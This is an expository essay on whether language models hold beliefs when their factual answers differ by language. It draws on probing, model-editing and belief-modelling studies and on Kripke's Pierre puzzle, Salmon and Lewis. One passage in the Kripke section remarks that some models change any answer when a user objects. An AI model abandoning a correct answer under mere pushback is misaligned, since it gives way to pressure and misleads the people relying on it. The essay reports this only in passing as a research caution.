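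For each language, the team also looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In nine of the 12 languages, all but English, French and Spanish, most of the errors from using this cut-off were facts that the model recalled even though they fell below it. Chinese had 296 of these. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases largely to transfer from English, mostly for relations that involve names. However, the Chinese cut-off was 502 documents, so the model could have learned some of the 296 from Chinese text. The model seems to learn facts in both ways, though the team finds that it learns fewer through transfer.

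The effect of model size is harder to judge. The English–Arabic score rose from 0.9 percent in the small model to 5.9 percent in the large one, but the score for the two copies of English didn't improve. The editing studies used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the best clue about the largest models is behavioural. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their British and American knowledge when Afolabi and colleagues asked in Nigerian languages. There can hardly be enough Yorùbá text about American statistics to teach a model those figures separately, so these models must be using what they learned from other languages, probably English. Separate storage may therefore be common in small models but mostly limited in the largest ones to facts that the training text treats differently in each language.

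### Telling which facts a model shares

A model may keep separate copies of some facts and not others, so researchers have to check each fact. When a model asked in Swahili names Toronto as Canada's capital, they could start with its training text, if the developer has published it. If many Swahili documents call Toronto the capital, a separate copy is plausible. If almost none do, the model more likely answers Toronto because it is the better-known city, or because it failed to recall Ottawa. If hardly any Swahili text mentions Ottawa and the model still names it in response to some Swahili wordings, it must have learned the fact in another language.

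Next, researchers could edit the model to answer Halifax instead of Ottawa in English. They would reword the English question to check that the edit changed more than the response to one phrase, then ask in Swahili and compare the answer with the unedited model's. If the two languages share the fact, the edited model should sometimes answer Halifax in Swahili. If the model wrongly answers Toronto in Swahili, the test is harder to interpret, because a recall failure would hide the edit. Researchers would first need a general repair that contains no information about Canada, such as the averaged hidden states that Lu and colleagues added to bring out right answers.

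If the Swahili answer follows the English edit to Halifax after the repair, it comes from the same stored fact as the English answer. If it remains Toronto after the repair, the edit and several rewordings, that suggests a separate Swahili copy. Editing the fact in Swahili and testing it in English would check the result. Ottawa isn't ideal for this test because English and Swahili spell it the same way, so an edit could pass between them through the spelling alone. A fact whose subject and answer both have different names in the two languages would give a clearer result.

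## When a stored fact counts as a belief

Finding a fact in a model's weights doesn't settle whether the model believes it, even if several languages share a single stored copy. A printed atlas stores the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, but nobody thinks the atlas believes it. If the Swahili edition gives Toronto by mistake, the publisher has made an error, and there is no further question about which city the atlas believes is the capital. Unlike an atlas, a model can use the fact, for example to work out which river runs past Canada's capital. Philosophers disagree about how much of this kind of use belief requires.

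### What three kinds of account require

On *representational* accounts, believing that Ottawa is Canada's capital means having an internal state that represents it as the capital and shapes what the believer infers and does. An atlas contains the representation, but nothing in the atlas uses it. To apply such an account to a language model, researchers have to examine the model's internal states.

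*Dispositional* accounts, such as Schwitzgebel's, identify belief with a pattern in what someone tends to say, do and feel. Inner workings matter only through their effects on that pattern. A model that names Ottawa as Canada's capital in English and Toronto in Swahili shows part of the pattern for each belief.

*Interpretive* accounts attribute beliefs to a system according to how well those beliefs predict what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. In the Canada case, an interpreter would check whether "it believes the capital is Ottawa" predicts the model's behaviour in both languages about as well as "it believes Ottawa in English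 and Toronto in Swahili" does.

These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model's hidden states represent Ottawa as Canada's capital while it reads a question in Swahili, but it always answers Toronto. A representational account might count this as a belief that Ottawa is the capital, but a dispositional account based only on the model's Swahili behaviour would not.

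### Four conditions for an internal state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, sets out four conditions for counting something inside a model as a belief. They look inside the model because its behaviour is harder to use as evidence than a person's. Economists can find out what people think is likely by paying them for accurate forecasts, but they can't pay a model. Researchers can, however, read and change every hidden state in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. A tag can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

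*Accuracy* means that the tags are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs well. The condition applies to a whole set of facts, so a model can meet it and still believe something false about Canada. Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties, such as being easy to check online, correlate with truth in any usable test set. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) retested probes that other researchers had trained on plain statements. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

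*Coherence* means that the tags fit together. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the tag for true, so should "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work on sentences that join two claims. Coherence alone is too weak, because a tag for "most Westerners believe this" could also be fairly consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss rewordings rather than translations, but a translation is a rewording that keeps the meaning. If the tag is "true" for the English sentence about Ottawa and "false" for the Swahili one, the model is incoherent on this point, even though its tags about Canada could be coherent within English.

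*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the tags works across subjects. If truth lay in one direction for cities and the opposite direction for arithmetic, researchers would need two ways of reading it, and the model would not be uniform. Likewise, a fact available only in English fails this condition if the method that reads truth from English sentences detects nothing in Swahili ones, or if Swahili needs its own method. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracks truth in different ways for different subjects has beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation.

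Treating uniformity as a pragmatic requirement has an odd consequence. If someone discovered a rule for converting Swahili hidden states into English ones, the model would count as more uniform even though it had not changed. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide when it is useful for researchers to talk about belief, but it is harder to accept as an account of what the model believed all along.

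*Use* means that the model tends to rely on the tag when it generates text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start recommending something worse, such as a newspaper. Pushing the state for "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" towards false should change both the model's English answer and its advice on where to go to see the Canadian parliament.

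An English-only fact most clearly fails the use condition. It guides the model's English answers but not its Swahili ones, so it functions as a belief only some of the time. Since the condition requires only a tendency to use the fact, one wrong Swahili answer about Canada wouldn't matter much, but the same failure across most facts and most low-resource languages would.

### The conditions applied to real models

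In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions with linear probes on hidden states and on single attention heads. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, which bears on accuracy. To test use, they steered the models by shifting activations along the direction a probe had learned, and this reliably changed what the models did next. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for individual heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which roughly treats a belief as whatever state plays a belief's part in thought and action.

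Steering shows that a direction influences a model's output, but not that the direction represents truth. Steering along a direction that represented "sounds familiar" might also make the model call more statements true. The umbrella case is a stricter test because the output has to change in the way it would if the model's belief changed. The four conditions don't mention language, so a model could meet them fairly well in English and still give wrong answers in Swahili.

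### Truth probes in several languages

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, trained probes on about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France", translated by machine into 15 other languages. They trained a separate probe for each language. The table gives the accuracy for two of their five models.

| Language | Gemma 7B | Qwen 7B |
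|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| French | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Russian | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Tamil | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Oriya | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Li and colleagues also compared the directions the probes had learned. In a smaller Qwen model, tested on hotel reviews labelled positive or negative, the German and French directions had a similarity above 0.6 with the English one in most layers. For languages such as Tamil and Oriya, the similarity with English was typically below 0.3. The pattern was similar for the statements about cities.

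When a probe does no better than guessing, its direction is mostly noise and will not resemble the English direction. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that these models represent truth along a different direction in Tamil. The low scores may also reflect badly translated city names, or names that the models couldn't read. For Tamil and Oriya in Qwen, the results fit a model that has no usable truth signal, at least for these sentences.

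A more elaborate detector seems to transfer better. In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) gave models questions with proposed answers and trained a classifier on hidden states from many layers to spot the false answers. They report that it also worked in French, Bangla and Amharic. However, its inputs include how sure the model is of the next word, so it may detect confidence rather than truth. In one of the two datasets, the false answers came from a small model and the true ones from a reference list, so the classifier could also have learned how each kind of answer tends to look.

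The evidence closest to the Canada case comes from Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*. They tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims, half of them true, in eight languages. A linear probe could distinguish true claims from false ones in every language, even in Arabic on the smallest model, whose own verdicts in Arabic were close to chance. They propose that the truth signal in other languages is the same as the one in English, but rotated.

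They illustrate this with hidden states of three numbers, in a model whose verdict depends only on the first. In English, true claims are at (2, ±1, 0) and false ones at (−2, ±1, 0), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, true claims are at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0), and false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). Truth now depends on the second number, which the verdict ignores. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5, 0), and turning the result by 90 degrees puts each claim exactly where its English counterpart is. In general, they replace a hidden state *h* with

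(*h* − μ_A)*R* + μ_E,

where μ_A and μ_E are the average states in the two languages and *R* is a rotation fitted on pairs of translated claims. The rotation preserves all distances, so it can't add information about which claims are true. After this change, the verdicts of all eight models improved.

This kind of conversion rule would make a model count as more uniform, but it doesn't show that the languages share one set of beliefs. Gaber and colleagues' two copies of English also largely lined up, even though the model had learned its facts separately in each. Two sets of beliefs about the same world might well have the same structure.

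Of the claims the models judged correctly in English, they misjudged an average of 15.7 percent in another language. These are the claims that matter here, but the main probe scores cover all held-out claims together, so a probe could score well overall and still fail on them. No study so far appears to have tested truth probes specifically on facts that a model answers differently across languages.

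Such a study could train a probe on Swahili statements that the model judges correctly, then apply it to the Swahili sentences about Ottawa and Toronto. If the probe marked the Ottawa sentence as true, the model's internal tag would conflict with its answer. If it marked the Toronto sentence as true, that would support the idea that the model has a separate belief in Swahili. Middling scores for both would suggest that the model has no settled view, or that the probe doesn't work on this fact.

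The choice of layer could change the result. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on these plain sentences from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. These probes had learned something closer to "this city goes with this country" than to truth. Probes trained on plain sentences also worked on negated ones only in the middle layers.

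Poulis and colleagues also found that truth became readable at later layers for arithmetic, and for counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, than for simple facts. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction that the probe learned. A probe trained in English could therefore fail in Swahili because truth becomes readable at a different layer or because the prompts differ. The test would need the same instruction in both languages, negated sentences in each, and a comparison at every layer.

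### One estimate on different scales

A model can give incompatible answers without having incompatible beliefs. For example, it might say that an event is 60 percent likely and then turn down a bet on it that pays two to one, which is worth taking if the chance is above a third. Smolin and Wilder asked whether such answers could come from a single underlying estimate that the model converts differently depending on the question.

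They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for things like a probability, a decision or a response to a bet. They then fitted one hidden number per case, *z*, between 0 and 1, and modelled each yes-or-no decision as

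logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and α_j and β_j belong to prompt *j*. β_j has to be positive, so a higher estimate always makes a yes more likely. A model says yes half the time when logit(*z*) equals −α_j/β_j, which gives the cut-off for that prompt.

For the strongest models, estimating the hidden number *z* from some of the answers ranked the others correctly in 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. Weaker models were less predictable, and their cut-offs for acting shifted with the framing, often rising when the choice was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can be usefully described as having degrees of belief, which the models report on scales that don't match. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions.

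The same method could treat Swahili as another framing. If the model's English and Swahili answers come from one estimate, a single *z* should predict both once each language has its own α and β. If the model has a separate belief in each language, adding a second number should improve the predictions. If it has no stable belief, neither the one-number nor the two-number version should predict its answers to reworded questions well.

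A difference in scale can explain why a model is surer in English or more inclined to say yes in Swahili, but it can't reverse the order of two answers, because β is positive. If the estimate for "Ottawa is the capital" is higher than the one for "Toronto is the capital", the model should say yes more often to Ottawa in every language. A reliable preference for Toronto in Swahili needs another explanation, which could be a separate belief or a failure to recall Ottawa. Piratla and colleagues found that most differences between languages are extra scatter around the same favourite answer, which suggests that such reversals are uncommon in strong models.

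Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide data in *SWORD* that can test the idea of different scales. They took 500 true statements, made false versions by swapping the subject or the object, and asked models to judge each statement in eight languages. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88 percent of the true statements in Korean and 80 percent in English. But it also accepted about 75 percent of the randomly swapped false statements in Korean, compared with 31 to 33 percent in English. If asked in Korean, it would probably accept both Ottawa and Toronto as Canada's capital.

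A lower cut-off for saying "true" in Korean can't explain all of this. Suppose that the model's scores for true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, and that only the cut-off differs between languages. A model with Llama's English record that accepted 75 percent of false statements in Korean, as Llama did, would then accept about 98 percent of true ones. Llama accepted 88 percent, so it was also worse at telling true from false in Korean. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed much smaller differences between the two languages, though it had also written the statements.

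The scale account also leaves open whether the belief belongs to the model or to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case, then sampled several probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model that starts reasoning in Swahili and concludes Toronto might therefore be said to believe that answer for that conversation, even if it would answer differently in others.

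### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some researchers reject talk of belief in language models because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth because it helps with prediction. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that if no internal state meets their conditions for belief, it probably isn't very useful to say that models believe things.

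A more specific objection is that a probe finds only something that correlates with truth. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* holds that examining a model's internal states is not enough to show that it has a belief. It describes a common method in which researchers list the typical features of a belief, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model has the belief if they find one. But many of those features are things a believer does, such as asserting the fact, drawing conclusions from it and acting on it. On this view, a probe reading of "true" can't establish a belief unless the model's behaviour supports it.

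A model's behaviour can also mislead us about what it believes. Park and colleagues found that, contrary to their expectation, models were usually at least as good at rejecting plausible falsehoods as falsehoods made by random substitution. They take this to suggest that the models judge by familiarity rather than by checking the fact. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can answer a question with perfect consistency, then stop giving that answer when the prompt contains mildly distracting material. Answers held up better when the model was also coherent on neighbouring questions. For Canada, testing this coherence means asking where the parliament sits as well as repeating the question about the capital.

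The objection is strongest if all the model's Swahili answers fit Toronto being the capital, including those about the parliament. A probe might still mark Ottawa as true, but nothing the model did in Swahili would support that result, and the state it detected would be no more a belief than a page in an atlas. But the same state might guide everything the model writes about Canada in English. Whether the model believes that Ottawa is the capital then depends on whether its behaviour in English counts when the question is in Swahili. Smolin and Wilder judge a belief attribution only by how well it predicts what a model does, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

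## Kripke's puzzle of the bilingual who contradicts himself

A person who speaks two languages well can also give conflicting answers in each language. In *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), the philosopher Saul Kripke invented such a person to show that our ordinary way of reporting beliefs can lead to absurd results.

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about a distant city called Londres, concludes that it is pretty, and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to London, to an ugly district that he and his neighbours rarely leave. Nobody there speaks French, so he picks up English by talking to people and never learns that "London" translates "Londres". He comes to accept the sentence "London is not pretty". He still accepts the French sentence because he thinks Londres and London are different cities. Does Pierre believe that London is pretty?

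### From what Pierre says to what he believes

Two principles connect Pierre's words with his beliefs. According to the *disquotation principle*, if a normal speaker of English, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then they believe that p. Here "p" stands for any ordinary, unambiguous sentence without words like "you", whose reference changes with context. A normal speaker uses words with their standard meanings. "On reflection" excludes slips and momentary confusion, and "sincerely" excludes lying, acting and irony. Each language has its own version of the principle. According to the *translation principle*, if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it into another language is also true.

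The argument has six steps:

1. Pierre is a normal French speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By the French disquotation principle, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true in French.
3. By the translation principle, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre is a normal English speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "London is not pretty".
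5. By the English disquotation principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.
6. Pierre is an excellent logician, who would never let contradictory beliefs pass.

Steps 3 and 5 imply that Pierre has contradictory beliefs, but given step 6, that isn't credible. He lacks a piece of information that logic alone can't supply.

Denying him either belief is no better. If Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty, he has changed his mind, though he insists that he hasn't. If he doesn't believe that London is not pretty, his beliefs differ from those of neighbours who know the same things about the city and say the same things in English. Kripke imagines an electric shock that destroys Pierre's French and his memories of France. Pierre would then be exactly like his neighbours, so we would have to say he shares their belief. But losing a language and some memories can't give anyone a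 new belief, so he must have had it before the shock.

A stronger principle makes the puzzle worse. It holds that a normal speaker who isn't reticent is disposed to assent to "p", sincerely and on reflection, if and only if that speaker believes that p. Suppose that in English Pierre accepts neither "London is pretty" nor its negation. The stronger principle then implies that he doesn't believe that London is pretty, while his assent in French implies that he does, so our own account of Pierre contradicts itself. The philosopher Nathan Salmon derives this contradiction in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* without assuming that Pierre is logical.

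### The same argument for a model

Suppose a model writes "Mji mkuu wa Kanada ni Toronto" when asked in Swahili for Canada's capital, and names Ottawa when asked in English. By the two principles, it believes both that Toronto is the capital and that Ottawa is. These beliefs conflict only if the model also accepts that Canada has just one capital. A model that says yes in English and no in Swahili when asked whether Ottawa is the capital would match Pierre more closely. Such answers are weak evidence of belief if the model says yes to almost anything, as Llama 3.1 8B nearly did in Korean in tests by Park and colleagues.

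The requirement that the speaker be normal already rules out misreadings, such as Llama 3 70B confusing Dijon with Rio in Hindi, because the model isn't using the name in the standard way.

The requirement of reflection excludes many more answers, because a single quick answer may be a slip. Piratla and colleagues traced most differences between languages to extra scatter in the answers. That scatter would largely disappear if "on reflection" meant the answer a model gives most often over many attempts, in several wordings.

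Step 6 has no counterpart for the model, because nobody stipulates that it is an excellent logician. If the rest of the argument works, we can accept without paradox that the model has contradictory beliefs, which is roughly the separate-beliefs view.

The stronger principle still produces a contradiction, because the model accepts Ottawa in English and not in Swahili. But the principle is implausible for language models, since even the strongest models often fail to recall facts they have stored, as Calderon and colleagues found. If at least some stored facts count as beliefs, a model's failure to state one is weak evidence that it lacks the belief. Salmon rejects the stronger principle for Pierre too, because it leads to a contradiction even though Pierre's story is possible.

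### Whether the answer is sincere assent

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion into four groups, which define assertion by the norms that govern an utterance, its effects, its causes, or the commitments that come with it. A model's answer might count as an assertion by its effects, since people learn from it, but not by its causes. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an objection based on causes, that assertion is intentional and so a system without real intentions can't assert anything. One response is to call the output "quasi-assertion" and ask whether it passes on knowledge any differently from assertion. With airport announcements, for example, we don't usually worry about whether the speaker is a person or a computer.

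The cause of the answer matters for the puzzle, however. Salmon counts verbal assent as sincere only if belief in the proposition causes it in the appropriate way. This makes the disquotation principle true almost by definition, because nobody can sincerely assent to something without believing it. That protects the principle from Kripke's doubts but makes it useless for finding out what a model believes, because we would have to know that the Swahili answer came from a belief before applying the principle to it. We can usually presume this with people, but a model might write "Toronto" only because that name appears more often near "Kanada" in its training text.

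*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence on whether models treat assertion as a sign of belief. It tests them on Moore's paradox, in which a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true yet sounds absurd, because people who assert something normally imply that they believe it. The study built sentences of this form from 200 statements and asked 12 models whether an imagined speaker, Robin, made sense in saying them. Like people, the models mostly rated the sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than plain contradictions. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 points with reasoning switched on and 40 points with it off.

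So the models distinguish asserting from reciting, but they do less well at connecting an assertion with the speaker's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin could say if her evidence showed that something was true but she didn't believe it, and the models had her deny it. Yet when given the paradoxical sentence, they accepted that Robin could be in that state. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning. The team concludes that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The questions were about Robin, so they don't test whether a model's own answers express beliefs. But the results weaken one reason for presuming that they do, which is that a model understands what asserting something commits it to.

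### Whether the two questions express one proposition

The model's answers conflict only if "Kanada" in the Swahili question and "Canada" in the English one refer to the same country. Some philosophers doubt that names in a model's output refer to anything. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reports Steffen Koch's view that they do, because the training text links them to people who used the names to refer. The paper denies that link but argues that the output can still have meaning and be true or false, through a derivative kind of reference. On either account, it would be odd for "Kanada" to refer to anything but Canada.

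Even if "Kanada" and "Canada" both refer to Canada, the Swahili and English sentences might express different propositions. On a view that goes back to John Stuart Mill, a name contributes only the thing it names, so the sentences express the same proposition. On a rival view, which Kripke attributes to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, each speaker associates a name with a description that determines what it refers to. The propositions could then differ if the model connected the two names with different facts.

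Kripke argues that descriptions don't remove the puzzle. Pierre could think of both Londres and London as the largest city in England and the site of Buckingham Palace if he supposed that "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries, each with its own palace. Refusing to translate "Londres" as "London" doesn't solve the puzzle either, because it also arises for ordinary nouns. Pierre could think that "lapin" and "rabbit" name two similar species. The Swahili sentence about Canada translates into English as straightforwardly as "Londres est jolie" does, so if the argument fails for a model, the disquotation principle is more likely to be at fault than translation.

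### Believing under two guises

Salmon accepts steps 3 and 5 and concludes that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. What he rejects is the assumption that a rational person never has them. Pierre's situation excuses him. In a later paper, the same philosopher, writing as Salmón (2023), in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?*, explains how this can happen. People believe a proposition through a *guise*, a way of taking it. To believe *p* is for there to be a guise *g* such that

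*x* grasps *p* by means of *g*, and BEL(*x*, *p*, *g*),

where BEL stands for inward assent to *p* under *g*. A person withholds belief in *p* if there is some guise under which they grasp *p* without assenting to it. Pierre assents to the proposition that London is pretty under his French guise and withholds assent under his English one, so he both believes it and withholds belief. That isn't a contradiction, because the guises differ.

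Let *e* and *s* be the model's guises for English and Swahili. On both the uneven-access view and the separate-beliefs view, the model assents under *e*, but not under *s*, to the claim that Ottawa is the capital. The views differ over whether it assents under *s* to the claim that Toronto is the capital. On the separate-beliefs view it does, and on the uneven-access view it writes "Toronto" without assenting to that claim. Assent under one guise is enough for belief, so on both views the model believes that Ottawa is the capital.

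It is hard to say what a guise is in a language model. One candidate is the internal vector that represents the subject of the question. The editing experiments by Verma and colleagues suggest that this vector can differ a lot between languages. But every rewording changes the hidden states a little. If each rewording brought its own guise, any scatter of answers would count as a set of beliefs, and the no-stable-belief view would never apply. So a Swahili guise would have to stay the same across many Swahili wordings.

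Sean Crawford tries to avoid guises by saying that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that he himself doesn't believe it. Salmón objects that someone who fails to recognise himself in a mirror might think "that person doesn't believe it" without doubting it himself. Crawford's version would also require the model to have beliefs about its own beliefs, and its answer about Canada is no evidence that it does.

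*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) instead counts belief tokens, the particular beliefs someone has, rather than belief types, which group beliefs by content. This way of counting suits a model that stores separate copies of a fact, since researchers can edit the copies one at a time, but it doesn't settle whether a stored copy is a belief.

### Lewis's reply

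The philosopher David Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepts that Pierre believes that London is pretty, that he believes that it is not, and that he isn't inconsistent. He concludes that a simple analysis of belief reports must be wrong. The analysis has three parts:

- "Pierre believes that London is pretty" attributes to Pierre a belief in the proposition that "London is pretty" expresses.
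- That proposition is true in exactly those possible worlds, or ways things could have been, where London is pretty.
- Beliefs are inconsistent if there is no possible world where all of them are true.

There is no possible world where London is both pretty and not pretty, so the analysis makes Pierre inconsistent. Lewis blames its first part. He imagines a world where Bristol has become beautiful and the French call it Londres, while London has decayed into slums. Pierre hears and sees exactly what he does in our world, and nothing he believes is false, yet London is ugly. So the belief he expresses with "Londres est jolie" can't strictly be that London is pretty. His belief is about whatever plays the role of London for him, and two things play that role, one for each name.

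To apply this to the model, we would look for a possible world that fits all its answers in both languages. That world would need two countries, one called Canada in English with its capital at Ottawa, and one called Kanada in Swahili with its capital at Toronto. If the model never connects the two names, its beliefs would be consistent on Lewis's account. But if it translates one name as the other and names the same prime minister for both countries, no such world exists, and the model is inconsistent.

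Lewis describes beliefs as states inside the head. He says that if what someone believes also depends on which city their words are about, there is no reason to expect a logician to notice every contradiction. The same choice between two ways of describing belief arises for models. A researcher looking for a belief in hidden states is looking for an internal state, while a user who wants to know whether the model is right about Canada also cares which country "Kanada" refers to.

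### The view that the principles fail

Kripke says he has no firm solution, but suggests that cases like Pierre's strain our normal practice of attributing beliefs so much that it may break down. Salmon reads him as favouring the view that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is neither true nor false. Salmon replies that the disquotation principle follows from reasonable definitions of a normal speaker, reflection and sincere assent, whereas the claim that rational people never have contradictory beliefs is speculative. His argument seems persuasive about Pierre, but it depends on assent being sincere, and nobody knows how to check that in a model.

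If Kripke's suggestion is right, "the model believes that Ottawa is the capital" might be neither true nor false, even though we could state exactly what the model writes in each language and how its weights produce it. The no-stable-belief view differs because it holds that the model's answers are unsteady, whereas Pierre repeats his French and English sentences with complete confidence and only our reports of his beliefs go wrong. Kripke insists that a full description, such as a list of the sentences Pierre accepts, doesn't settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Such a description is enough for engineers who only want to fix the Swahili answer.

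### Where the comparison fails

Pierre doesn't know that Londres is London, but a model can often translate the names. Kripke doesn't apply the disquotation principle to someone who accepts "Jones is a doctor" but not "Jones is a physician", because that speaker either misunderstands one of the words or could correct himself by reflecting. He does apply it to Pierre, who could not find his mistake by reflection alone. A model that can translate "Kanada" as "Canada" resembles the confused speaker more than it does Pierre, so by Kripke's standard its Swahili answer is not enough to give it a belief about Toronto.

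Liu and colleagues found that translating names well doesn't guarantee consistent answers. To test translation, they gave models three examples of translated names and had them translate a fourth. In the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, some pairs of languages scored high on translating answers but much lower on consistency. Few pairs scored high on consistency but much lower on translation. These scores are for whole pairs of languages, so they don't show that the model translated both names in a particular fact and still contradicted itself about it. Some of the inconsistency may also come from facts that the model lacks.

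A model can also translate a name on request without using the translation when it answers a question. If a model answers Ottawa in Swahili once it has translated the question, its earlier answer was unreflective and so did not meet the conditions of the disquotation principle. The models closest to Pierre may be those that Gaber and colleagues trained on two copies of English, since they never matched the words of one copy with those of the other.

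Pierre also reasons well within each language but can't combine his beliefs across them. Kripke has him accept in French that if New York is pretty, so is Londres, and in English that London is not pretty, yet Pierre can't conclude that New York isn't pretty. We could similarly tell a model in Swahili that a conference will take place in the capital of Kanada, tell it in English that Canada's capital is Ottawa, and ask where to go. If it names Ottawa, it has made a connection that Pierre couldn't.

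Pierre has good grounds for both of his sentences, but a model's wrong answer may be a guess. In a short reply to Kripke, *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, Goldstein argues that Pierre would give up both beliefs on learning that Londres is London. He would see that his evidence for each was too weak, since London is pretty in some parts and ugly in others. Canada has only one capital, so a model that had guessed Toronto in Swahili should settle on Ottawa once someone points out that Kanada is Canada. A model with a separate Swahili belief might defend Toronto. Researchers would have to challenge the correct English answer in the same way, because some models change any answer when a user objects.

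Researchers could try Kripke's imaginary electric shock on a model by switching off blocks of weights, as Bandarkar and colleagues did. If engineers removed the English fact about Ottawa and the model kept answering Toronto in every Swahili wording, the Swahili answer wouldn't depend on the English fact. But it could still be a habitual guess, so the argument that Pierre must have had the belief before the shock doesn't carry over to the model.

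The puzzle doesn't need two languages, and this feature does carry over to models. Kripke's other character, Peter, hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a Polish statesman with the same name. Not realising that they are one man, he accepts both "Paderewski had musical talent" and "Paderewski had no musical talent". Models also give uneven answers within English, as when GPT-5 recalled fewer of its stored facts when asked reversed questions. Hardly anyone would say that GPT-5 has one set of beliefs for each direction, so those who attribute a separate Swahili belief to a model need to explain why a change of language is different.

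## Fragmented belief with language as the dividing line

People also act on different information in different situations, even when they speak only one language. Some philosophers explain this by dividing what a person believes into *fragments*, bodies of information that guide the person under some conditions and not others. A model that answers Ottawa in English and Toronto in Swahili might likewise have two fragments, divided by language. But the examples that led philosophers to this idea don't involve language, so the claim that a model's information divides by language needs an argument.

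### A street and a railway in Princeton

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs can't all be true. Lewis says that each was true according to his beliefs, but that the three taken together were not. One fragment of his beliefs had the street running east–west and parallel to the railway, and another had the railway running north–south and parallel to the street. He used different fragments in different situations and never reasoned from both at once. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

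Robert Stalnaker defends a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). In a passage that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes, he says that someone can be in "two stable belief states" at once, each of which shows in different kinds of situation. Such a person isn't undecided, and by the same reasoning, neither is a model that always names Ottawa as Canada's capital in English and always names Toronto in Swahili.

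Lewis's case resembles the model's more closely than Pierre's does, because Lewis could have found his mistake just by thinking about it.

### From one map to an atlas

Philosophers usually model belief as a single body of information that guides everything a person does. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that this model fails in everyday cases. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she answers "Yes, of course." If her credence in Gretl was high, she should have been able to answer the open question, and if it was low, she should have hesitated over the yes-or-no question. In another case, a storm cuts the power during a film, and the viewer goes upstairs to check email on a computer that needs the same power. The viewer knows how power cuts work but doesn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

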